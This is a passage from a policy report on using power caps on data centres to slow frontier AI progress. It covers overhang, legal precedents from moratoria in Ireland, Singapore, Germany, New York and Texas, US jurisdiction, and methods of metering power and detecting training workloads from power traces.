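His argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. Researchers could test it against the company's records, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it was judging a company free to buy more computing, so its view is weak evidence about one that has reached a power limit.

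The size of the labour speed-up is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling overall progress would at first have taken four to nine times as much labour, because training and experimental compute also contribute. Sustaining the faster pace takes more, perhaps ten times as much by now, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a labour speed-up of about 12 times.

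Some researchers had found much smaller numbers hard to believe. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. If METR is right about the doubling, either the labour speed-up has become very large or compute contributed more than METR thinks. A power cap would be more effective in the second case.

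### What falling prices mean for a cap

The cost of using AI is falling much faster than chips are improving. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

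Under a cap, this trend would let companies offer today's capabilities to many more people using the same amount of power. A government worried about job losses might find that AI kept spreading quickly even though the most advanced models were improving more slowly.

The 13-fold figure is a poor measure of progress at the frontier. Prices include profit margins, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. The cost of reaching a particular score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower overall decline of five- to tenfold a year and attributed it to better hardware, competition and better algorithms. It also cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold for two mathematics tests, so the rate depends heavily on the benchmark.

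Even if better algorithms caused all of the 13-fold decline beyond chip efficiency and helped training as much as inference, the simple calculation would put progress under a cap at 71% of the uncapped pace. The true figure is probably lower. Many cheap models are also distilled, meaning that developers train them on the outputs of larger, stronger models. A cap that delayed the stronger models would eventually delay their cheaper successors.

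### Chinese developers as a comparison

American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips, which makes them a rough test of what happens when computing is scarce. Their best models are only some months behind the American ones, which might suggest that limits on computing have little effect.

In the simple model, where effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay about 11 months behind as long as both kept growing at the same rate. A power cap would instead slow growth, so the gap between capped and uncapped progress would widen. Physical compute would be nearly three times lower than without the cap after one year and 23 times lower after three.

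Distillation also makes the comparison less useful, because a Chinese developer can learn from the outputs of American models without repeating all the experiments behind them. Under a worldwide cap, developers would have no uncapped leader to learn from. If only the United States imposed a cap, American companies could copy some advances made elsewhere, although they would no longer be in the lead.

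Chinese companies have more chips than the export rules allow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $3 million for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, that would buy roughly 1,000 racks, enough to fill a site of almost 200 MW. Smuggled chips probably cost more, so the actual number of racks may be lower.

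The restrictions also leave companies different ways to adapt. A Chinese company with less efficient chips can make up some of the difference by using more electricity. A company under a power cap cannot do that, but it can buy the most efficient chips available. Chinese progress is therefore useful as evidence that developers adapt to scarcity, but less useful for estimating how much a power cap would slow them.

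### Moving power from customers to research

A company that reaches its cap can keep expanding research for a while by moving power from serving users to research. In the earlier example, a company has 300 MW for research and 700 MW for serving users. Moving half of the serving power would raise research to 650 MW, or 2.2 times as much. If the company wanted its research compute to grow fourfold a year, and better chips supplied a factor of 1.4 of that, the extra power would sustain the growth for about nine months. Moving all of the serving power would extend that to 14 months but leave the company unable to serve its users.

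The company might not have to turn many users away. If better models and chips cut the energy per answer to a third, the company could handle the same requests with 233 MW and free 467 MW for research. Growing demand would use some of this saving. The company would also have to weigh research against the revenue that pays for it. Calero points out that lower revenue would slow development by reducing investment.

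A laboratory could also stop all its experiments and put its research compute into training a single model. Final training runs use only about a tenth of that compute, so the run could be up to ten times as large as usual. This would speed up the next model but slow later ones. Calero's separate cap on training runs is partly meant to prevent this.

Under a national cap, companies could also take power from one another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. If frontier developers had 40% of the capacity, for example, they could increase their compute 2.5-fold by outbidding everyone else. With more efficient chips as well, they could keep growing fourfold a year for more than ten months. A national cap might therefore raise prices for ordinary users well before it slowed frontier developers,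 unless each developer had its own limit.

A regulator could notice this early only if it knew how companies were dividing their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its own compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make such figures more useful.

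### Overhang and the length of a cap

Calero argues that a short pause could gain little useful time, or even lose some, because of an overhang. If governments banned the largest training runs for six months, chip makers would still improve their products, companies would still add computers, and researchers would still find better methods. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, developers could start the next training run with about 3.5 times as much as before the pause. The first models after the pause would therefore improve unusually quickly.

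Calero expects this catch-up to recover most, but not all, of the delay. The timing matters because he wants more time in the critical window, when preparation does the most good. If a pause ended before that window and the catch-up happened during it, society would have slightly less time there than with no pause.

A power cap would create a different kind of overhang, mainly a shortage of physical compute. Developers would use better chips and algorithms as they arrived, so those gains would not all come at once when the cap was lifted. Over three years, compute would grow 2.7-fold under a fixed cap instead of 64-fold. Companies could not close that gap immediately if they first had to build power plants, data centres and chip factories.

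Computing capacity could recover much faster after a limit ended if the sites already existed. A site that had cut its power from 100 MW to 19 MW under a falling cap could return to 100 MW as soon as the cap ended, provided its owner had kept enough chips and cooling equipment. Finished buildings and stockpiled chips would also speed recovery. A limit on new construction would therefore allow a smaller sudden jump than a limit that kept existing sites partly idle.

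Overhang is also a problem while a limit is in force. If algorithms improved threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, a training run that needed 100 MW today would need only about 1.4 MW in three years, if it took the same time. More companies and countries could then afford to train a model that the limit was supposed to prevent. Those subject to the limit would also gain more by breaking it. Slower algorithmic progress would reduce this problem, but a government could not count on that.

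Calero proposes a long slowdown that begins before the critical window and continues through it. A cap that rose gradually would let capabilities advance while giving people more time at each stage. It would also release some of the overhang as it rose. If progress eventually approached natural limits, governments might be able to lift the cap without causing a jump in capabilities.

A long cap could also make the overhang grow more slowly. Chip makers learn by producing large quantities, and high sales pay for their factories and research, so five years of weaker demand could slow how quickly chips improve. Calero is unsure how large this effect would be. Companies currently want more computing than they can get, so demand might stay above supply even with a cap.

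Moving slowly has risks. Thieves would have more time to steal a dangerous model, and limits on individual companies might restrict only the leaders while others caught up. Calero accepts that a full pause could be better if the danger would appear suddenly or without reliable warning signs, or if preparation would take too long even at a slower pace.

How fast the power cap should rise or fall depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of compute, the cap would have to fall by about 18% a year to halve the pace of AI progress. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, the cap could rise by about 43% a year and still halve the pace. A government could start with a cautious rate and adjust it after seeing how quickly models improved under the cap. To do so, it would have to track the laboratories' unreleased models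 as well as those they sold.

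## Giving the limit legal force

A government would need legal power to impose a limit, whatever the number. Several governments have already stopped or slowed data-centre construction with powers they held for other reasons, mostly over grid connections and environmental permits. A limit on AI could use much of the same law and procedure, but it would also need some provisions that none of these governments has.

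| Rule | Legal form | Sites covered | What it restricts | Existing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2021 | Regulator's direction to grid companies | New data centres | Grid connections | Keep their connections |
| Ireland, 2025 | Regulator's connection policy | New data centres, with the main criteria above 10 MVA | Connections without new generation | Keep their connections |
| Singapore, since 2019 | Government pause, then competitive allocation | New data centres | Total new megawatts | Keep running |
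| Germany, 2023 | Statute | 300 kW and above | High PUE and wasted heat | Looser PUE limits, from a later date |
| European Union, 2023 | Directive | 500 kW of IT power and above | Nothing, but operators must report | Must report |
| New York, July 2026 | Governor's executive order | 50 MW and above | State environmental permits | Keep running, but may need a permit to expand |
| Texas, August 2026 | Governor's directive | Mainly 75 MW and above | Grid connections | Keep running |
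| Texas, September 2026 | Governor's letter | All data-centre projects | State environmental permits | Keep running |

### Ireland's connection terms

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU did not consider this a moratorium, which it thought would go against government policy. But the criteria were so demanding that the law firm William Fry, in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, calls the result a de facto moratorium.

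Data centres' electricity use kept rising despite the direction. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, their share of the country's metered consumption rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Sites that already had connections when the freeze began could keep adding computers, which left room for several more years of growth.

The CRU replaced the direction on 12 December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the main criteria for a data centre that wants to import more than 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or close to 10 MW for such a site. One is whether it can provide new dispatchable generation, which operators can turn up on demand, on site or nearby. It must also bring new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its annual demand. The regulator also considers location, and Nowicka still describes Dublin as effectively closed until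 2028.

These obligations are heavy. A site drawing a steady 100 MW would need enough new renewable generation to average 80 MW, or about 270 MW of wind turbines if they produced 30% of their rated output over the year. But the rule only makes growth more expensive and sets no total limit, so a developer who can pay may build as large a site as the grid can take.

The CRU's *New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres* sets one useful precedent by keeping other large users, such as manufacturers, under the existing policy. A regulator can therefore treat data centres as a separate class of customer even when a factory would put the same load on the grid.

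### Singapore's fixed allocation

Singapore has come closest to capping the power of a group of sites. It stopped the construction of new data centres in 2019 (Mallesons, *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application (DC-CFA2)*) and has since released capacity in small amounts. After lifting the moratorium, it awarded 80 MW of projects in 2023 (Caillavet, 2025, *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*). A second competition opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW on offer.

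To qualify, applicants had to achieve a PUE of 1.25 or better at full IT load and get at least half their power from approved green sources, among other conditions that Withers lists in *Singapore’s second data centre call for application*. Four of the 20 proposals won. w.media's *Singapore’s DC-CFA2 winners announced; third CFA possible* (2026) reports 200 MW for each winner, but the government's own announcement, EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected*, gives 200 MW as the provisional total for all four. By the government's figure, the two competitions have released 280 MW in seven years, about a quarter of the capacity of the New Carlisle site. Over the same period, developers built large campuses in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait.

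EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) puts strengthening Singapore's standing as a hub for AI and data-centre investment first among the competition's aims, so the government was not rationing capacity to hold back AI. A government that wanted to do so could keep the procedure and change the selection criteria, for example by reserving capacity for hospitals, banks and ordinary cloud services. The agencies will review the need for another round in 18 to 24 months, which gives them a regular occasion to reconsider how much capacity to allow.

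### Efficiency and reporting rules in Europe

Germany regulates how efficiently data centres use electricity. Its Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, covers sites with a connected load of at least 300 kW. A site that opens from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. New sites must also reuse part of their energy, mostly as heat for nearby buildings. The required share starts at 10% for sites that open from July 2026 and rises to 20% for those that open from July 2028. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to cut the act back to what EU law requires. The EU directive in force at the time set no maximum PUE, so the German limits may not last.

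The law applies to existing sites, which makes it a useful model in that respect even though it does not cap computing. It gives those sites a looser standard and several years' notice, and a falling power cap would probably have to do the same.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires the owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report each year on their energy and water use, waste heat and other measures. Reporting does not limit how much power they use, but a regulator would need a register like this before it could allocate megawatts. The main gap is that operators do not have to report how many AI chips they run or what they train on them. The 500 kW threshold would work well for an AI limit because a site of that size could hold only a few racks of the newest chips, so few important sites would fall below it.

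### New York's permit freeze

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, making New York the first American state to freeze permits for large data centres. The order covers sites that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. The Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand these sites, except those it had already judged complete. A discretionary permit is one that officials can refuse after weighing the merits. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that developers can still get routine approvals, including coverage under existing general permits for discharges into water. Local governments can also keep issuing their own permits.

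The order counts facilities on the same or adjoining land as one data centre, so a developer cannot avoid it by dividing a campus into 49 MW buildings. A developer can still avoid it by building a single site below 50 MW, and Davis Polk suggests that clients consider whether they can restructure a project to do so. Such a site may satisfy the governor's concerns about the grid, but it would defeat a limit on AI, because 49 MW built to NVIDIA's Rubin design could do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 weeks.

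The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and it specifically exempts Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York universities shared AI computers. A frontier developer could fairly describe much of its work as research, so a law meant to slow AI would need a much tighter definition.

Hochul has described the freeze as lasting about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline and runs until another state agency finishes an environmental study, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The stated reason for the freeze is that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large loads require. In May 2026 the state's connection queue held nearly 12,000 MW of data-centre requests, more than 8,000 MW of which arrived in 2025.

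Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. How much power they would have used is less clear, because many requests in a connection queue never become buildings and projects that need no discretionary state permit can go ahead. The state's more than 130 existing data centres keep running.

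State legislators had passed a stricter bill in June. It would impose a one-year moratorium on sites of 20 MW or more and set separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill, which was still on its way to her desk in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). If the bill became law, its moratorium could cover a project that a developer had cut to 49 MW.

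### The two pauses in Texas

Texas restricted data centres twice in 2026, first through the grid and then through environmental permits. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any could move forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts total connection requests at more than 474,000 MW, over five times the state's record peak demand, and attributes about 90% of that total to data centres.

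That would be roughly 427,000 MW of data centres, about 14 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, but most of it will never be built. The energy analysts BNEF gave a more realistic estimate, warning that the audit could delay 49,800 MW and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. They made this forecast in the first week, so it shows how much was at stake, not how much the audit delayed.

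Abbott's directive did not apply to sites already operating, according to Linklaters in *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Projects that generated their own power were also exempt from the directive, TechSpot reports, because they did not need a grid connection. The directive immediately delayed ERCOT's studies of new loads, mainly those of 75 MW and above, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, uses the same threshold and imposes disclosure and curtailment duties on large loads. Troutman Pepper Locke describes it as the foundation for the later measures.

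The second pause closed part of that gap. On 21 September Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The agency issues air-pollution permits for gas power plants and diesel generators, so a developer who avoided the grid would usually still need its approval.

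Some permits went through anyway. Two watchdog groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). They included at least six new permits for stormwater runoff from building sites, which a developer needs before clearing land (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). The agency suspended those six, then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications so that staff could look at each one. New York's order deliberately leaves similar routine permits available.

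The permit freeze ended on 13 November, after less than eight weeks, when Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres would affect communities. Ten days earlier, Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to present its full findings on 10 December, almost four weeks after permitting resumed.

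### Why these rules are not limits on AI

The reasons in these documents are about electricity, water, land and money. Ireland's regulator was balancing security of supply, grid constraints and carbon targets, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). Singapore wants more AI investment. Abbott wanted to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development" less than a year before his first pause. His audit covered cooling systems, tax breaks, noise and ownership, with no mention of chips or models.

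The purpose of each rule also determines when it stops applying. An Irish developer can get a grid connection by providing enough generating capacity. New York's freeze ends when the environmental study is complete, even if AI has become much more dangerous by then. The Texas permit freeze ended when officials had collected enough information.

Most of the rules restrict new connections or wasted energy. None caps the computing at an existing site, so operators can keep adding computing capacity by replacing their chips. Singapore controls the total number of megawatts added, but not the megawatts already in use.

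These rules could still slow AI by accident. A company that wanted a 500 MW site in Texas in August 2026 had to wait or go elsewhere, whatever the governor's reasons. But even if the restriction slowed AI, the government would have no legal duty to keep it, and the industry could get it lifted by solving the grid problem.

### What a cap on AI would need in law

A legislature would first have to state the limit's purpose, which is close to essential in the United States. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. If a utility regulator used a law about reliable and affordable electricity to refuse connections in order to slow AI, it would probably lose in court. In July 2026, the head of the Texas utility regulator asked legislators for more authority over data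 centres even for ordinary grid purposes.

A good purpose clause would name the danger and the cap's aim, such as keeping the growth of national AI computing capacity below a certain rate. Courts could then judge the regulator's decisions against that aim. The law would also need a test for when to end the cap, and that test should relate to AI rather than to whether the grid has enough capacity.

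Utility regulators know how to meter a site and write a connection agreement but have no particular knowledge of AI, while an AI agency understands AI but lacks that utility experience. It would make sense for the AI agency to set the limit and for grid companies to write each site's share into its connection agreement. Environmental regulators would then have to put the same figure into permits for on-site generators. As the Texas stormwater permits show, one office can easily keep approving what another has stopped. A shared register with a single identification number for each site would help prevent this.

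The law must also allow the cap to change. A scheduled cap with a review every two years or so seems the best design, but a new American regulation often takes a year or more to write and then faces lawsuits. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* also ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress should therefore set the starting cap, the yearly cut and the permitted range of adjustment in the statute. The cut should take effect automatically unless the agency decides otherwise. If the cap stayed fixed until the agency acted, a two-year lawsuit would let computing capacity almost double.

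International law has a precedent for this. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying it again.

Hospitals and ordinary cloud services need protection too, but exempting whole buildings would protect them poorly. A hospital may keep its records on rented servers in the same hall as a company training AI models. New York's "primarily used for" test would exempt the entire site if medical work took up most of it, but none of the site if medical work took up a third. A better rule might give each operator an allowance for essential services, based on its past use and separate from the capped power. The law could also leave out halls without dense racks, as the Sanders bill partly does, but it would then miss developers who spread their chips out.

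Finally, the government would have to decide what it owed the owners of existing sites. American courts give governments considerable latitude to ban building temporarily. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium on development around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. The courts' response to a cap that forced a running data centre to shut down most of its computers is harder to predict. They would probably apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action.

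Cutting existing sites by 1,000 MW would leave some $9 billion of buildings idle, along with chips that cost around $15 billion new, though owners could sell the chips. Germany faced a similar problem when it decided to close its coal plants. It held auctions in which owners stated the lowest payment they would accept to close. The first round, in 2020, retired 4,788 MW for about €317 million, or €66,000 a megawatt. Data-centre owners would want perhaps a hundred times as much per megawatt.

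Letting existing sites keep the power they already use and capping only growth would be far cheaper. But it would reward companies that had built quickly, and others would rush to build while the legislature was still debating. The law could discourage this by basing each site's allowance on its power use at a date before the bill became public. Long notice also helps because chips last only a few years, so owners can plan replacements around the schedule.

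### Federal, state and local powers in the United States

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales. States regulate retail sales, local distribution and most decisions about where to put power plants. Cities and counties usually control land use. A data centre may need approval at all three levels, so each can block a project, but none can easily impose a national limit on its own.

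The boundary between FERC's authority and the states' is in dispute. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to assert authority over how loads above 20 MW connect to the transmission system, which states had largely treated as their own jurisdiction. Most of the Texas grid has little connection with the rest of the country and falls largely outside FERC's control, so Abbott could reach data centres directly through the grid operator. In New York, Hochul used environmental permits, which her own administration issues.

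Local governments have also acted. Loudoun County in Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Its board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* counts more than 300 data-centre bills as part of the same national trend. A developer blocked by one county can usually build in another.

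States that wanted to limit AI itself would face an extra legal risk. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear power plants because the state's reason was economic. Nobody yet had a permanent way to dispose of the waste, and the state feared the cost. The Court said a moratorium based on radiation safety would have failed, because Congress had reserved that subject for the federal government.

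Congress has not reserved AI safety for the federal government in the same way. If it did, a state moratorium meant to keep electricity bills down could survive while an identical one meant to slow AI could not. State officials who worry about both therefore have a reason to mention only electricity bills, so official documents may not show all the reasons some legislators voted for a moratorium. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws adds to this incentive. It set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and called for federal legislation that would override many of them but leave most state rules on data-centre infrastructure in place.

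Only Congress could realistically impose a national power cap with AI as its stated purpose. Its authority over interstate commerce would very likely cover data centres, which serve customers across the country. Congress could also settle the question of state powers by making the federal cap a minimum standard and letting states set stricter limits.

### Moratoria as a form of oversight

A moratorium gives officials bargaining power when developers most need their approval. In Texas, for example, Abbott ordered the audit and threatened to deny a connection to any project that did not comply. By early November, about three months after the order, ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects. Officials could use the same method to collect information about chips, customers and training plans if a law authorised them to demand it. A pause also stops developers from getting projects approved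 under the old rules while legislators write new ones.

A moratorium is a clumsy instrument, though, because it covers unbuilt sites, while the most capable AI systems run in existing ones. It also works only while the threat is credible. Texas Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller called Abbott's August directive "all hat and no cattle", and critics of the September freeze could soon point to permits that had gone through.

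Pauses ordered by a governor are also easy to end. Abbott's office lifted the permit freeze before the public had seen the findings, and Public Citizen complained that the TCEQ had not explained how it would use them. A statute would be harder to reverse but can take much longer. New York's legislature passed its bill in June, and it still had not become law in December, whereas Hochul's order took effect the day she signed it.

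An executive order and a permanent law could work together if the order came first and had a fixed expiry date, which would press legislators to finish the law. Officials could also say in advance what information they wanted, publish it before permitting resumed, and refuse permits to projects that had not supplied it. Neither state took all of these steps, which would at least tell developers what they had to do to proceed and let the public check whether the pause had achieved anything beyond delay.

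## Measuring power and checking compliance

Inspectors could already check whether a known data centre stays under its power cap, using ordinary electricity meters in the right places. It is much harder to tell what the site computes with that power, or to find an undeclared site.

### Where the meters go

To measure facility power, inspectors would need a meter on every grid connection and every generator, including backup diesel generators. They would add up the readings and subtract any power the site sold back to the grid. On-site generators are usually on the customer's side of the utility's meters, so a rule would have to require extra meters for them.

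Batteries need meters that record power in both directions. Suppose a site takes 90 MW from the grid and 10 MW from gas turbines while its batteries discharge at 15 MW. Its facility power is 100 MW, but its equipment is using 115 MW. The batteries cannot discharge at this rate for long, and they return slightly less energy than they take in, so the cap still holds on average. Inspectors would also need the battery readings if they wanted to know what the computers were doing at a given moment.

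Fuel records offer a check on the generator meters. A turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 250 MWh of gas for every 100 MWh it generates, so low generator readings would be inconsistent with high gas bills. Aerial and satellite images can also show how many turbines are on a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines at the site.

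The operator benefits from a low reading, so somebody else should own the meters and fit them with tamper-evident seals. Within one country, the utility or the regulator could do this. Rival countries would each want to examine the meters first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends vetting such sensors extensively, partly to protect sensitive information. A reading every 15 minutes reveals very little about a company's models, but fast measurements close to a chip can reveal much more. Researchers have used them to reconstruct a neural network's design.

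### Averaging and error

The averaging period matters because chips training a model together pause about once a second. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), published measurements suggest that their power drops by about 30% during each pause. A load that alternates between 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds averages 91 MW. A 100 MW cap on momentary power would only just allow this load, but a 100 MW cap on the 15-minute average would leave room for about 10% more equipment.

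A monthly average would be too long, because a site with enough chips could run at 300 MW for ten days and then stand idle for twenty, finishing a training run in a third of the time. An average over 15 minutes or an hour would prevent this without penalising every brief peak.

Meters also have errors. At a 1,000 MW site, about the size of New Carlisle, a 0.5% error is 5 MW, enough to run about 3,600 H100s at 1.4 kW each. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Rubin chips drawing the same 5 MW could do ten times as much, using NVIDIA's 100 MW design and 8-bit numbers.

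This error hardly matters for a cap meant to slow the growth of computing. If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, a fixed cap allows 0.5% more computing in less than six days anyway. The error matters more if the aim is to rule out training runs above a certain size, because 5 MW could supply a small data centre.

Large sites often have several connections, which can reduce the error. If ten meters each measure 100 MW and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total falls from 5 MW to about 1.6 MW. Errors don't cancel if all ten meters are miscalibrated in the same way. The rule would also have to specify how to treat readings close to the limit. Requiring readings below 995 MW would make it harder to exceed the limit undetected, while penalising only readings above 1,005 MW would protect operators from false accusations.

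### The rhythm of training

In synchronous training, no chip can start the next batch of data until the slowest has finished. The chips therefore pause together, and the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

During inference, servers keep accepting new requests and finishing old ones, so the amount of work changes from one step to the next, and the fluctuations in power spread over many frequencies rather than following a common rhythm.

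Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a single meter for a whole site could detect the rhythm of training. An overheating chip or a congested network link can disrupt that rhythm by slowing a run for seconds to hours, so they used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a changing frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then looks for a series of strong frequencies that changes only gradually from one frame to the next.

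In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it varied by 0.4 cycles a second.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. It was 32% when each reading averaged over a full second, because the high and low parts of the cycle largely cancel out. A meter that records 15-minute averages can enforce a cap but can't show the rhythm. The meter should also be between the batteries and the computers, because batteries that protect the grid from power swings smooth out the same rhythm.

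With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Inspectors can reduce this number by combining evidence from many periods. Kimpson and colleagues did this over simulated 24-hour runs, and only three of 2,000 compliant runs set off an alarm.

Other repetitive work can also look like training, including scientific programs that repeat a similar loop and large batches of inference with a regular cycle. On a real A100, the chip's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 cycles a second when the load varied. Inspectors could list the known rhythms for each site, but they would need access to its hardware. Many operators would have permission to fine-tune existing models or do small training runs. The meter could detect these runs but could not reliably measure their size.

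The study's main weakness is that all the facility data came from a model. The model's training part uses published measurements, but the researchers wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real power traces. Companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. The method also looks only for synchronous training, while much of today's training consists of AI models attempting problems, which is closer to inference. Deliberate concealment weakens detection further, although it can use a lot of the operator's compute.

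### Measurements on single chips

Researchers have tested real hardware one chip at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The traces covered 25 non-AI workloads and the training and inference of 17 language models. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models absent from its training data.

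Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power when updating the model's parameters than during the preceding calculations, as memory speed limits the update. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one in every 256 readings, so a cheaper meter might work nearly as well.

Measuring the chips' power is difficult because someone has to reach the cables. A 100 MW site with H100s has about 71,000 chips, so inspectors would probably monitor a random sample. If 5% of the chips were training a model, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if each reading were 97% accurate, measuring each chip once would misclassify about two of the 60, so inspectors would have to repeat the measurements before drawing conclusions.

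A different approach is to ask operators to declare their work and then look for anything that does not match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of current recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. A detector learned what the current looked like during those activities and flagged current that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work.

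The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. When it monitored the recordings continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time.

An alarm in this system means that a program was undeclared, not necessarily that it was training an AI model. Undeclared ordinary non-AI programs kept the system in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

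The method also depends heavily on the original recordings of permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the detector treated nearly all idle time as suspicious. That mistake is easy to notice because it causes false alarms, but some flaws can make the detector miss training without causing any. Inspectors therefore have to be present when the recordings are made and later test the detector with known training.

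They would also have to record on several days. In one check, a detector based on about four minutes of recordings flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The experiment used one small model. A company that serves many models would have far more to declare, and nobody has shown how well the approach scales.

### How much computing a power reading can rule out

Inspectors enforcing a limit on total calculations would need to know how many calculations of any kind a site performed. They could not work this out even from a perfect power recording, because the energy needed for each operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. Energy use ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the number format made the biggest difference. Even among 16-bit operations,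 it ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the declared work took place and which number format it used. The energy reading then limits any additional work as follows:

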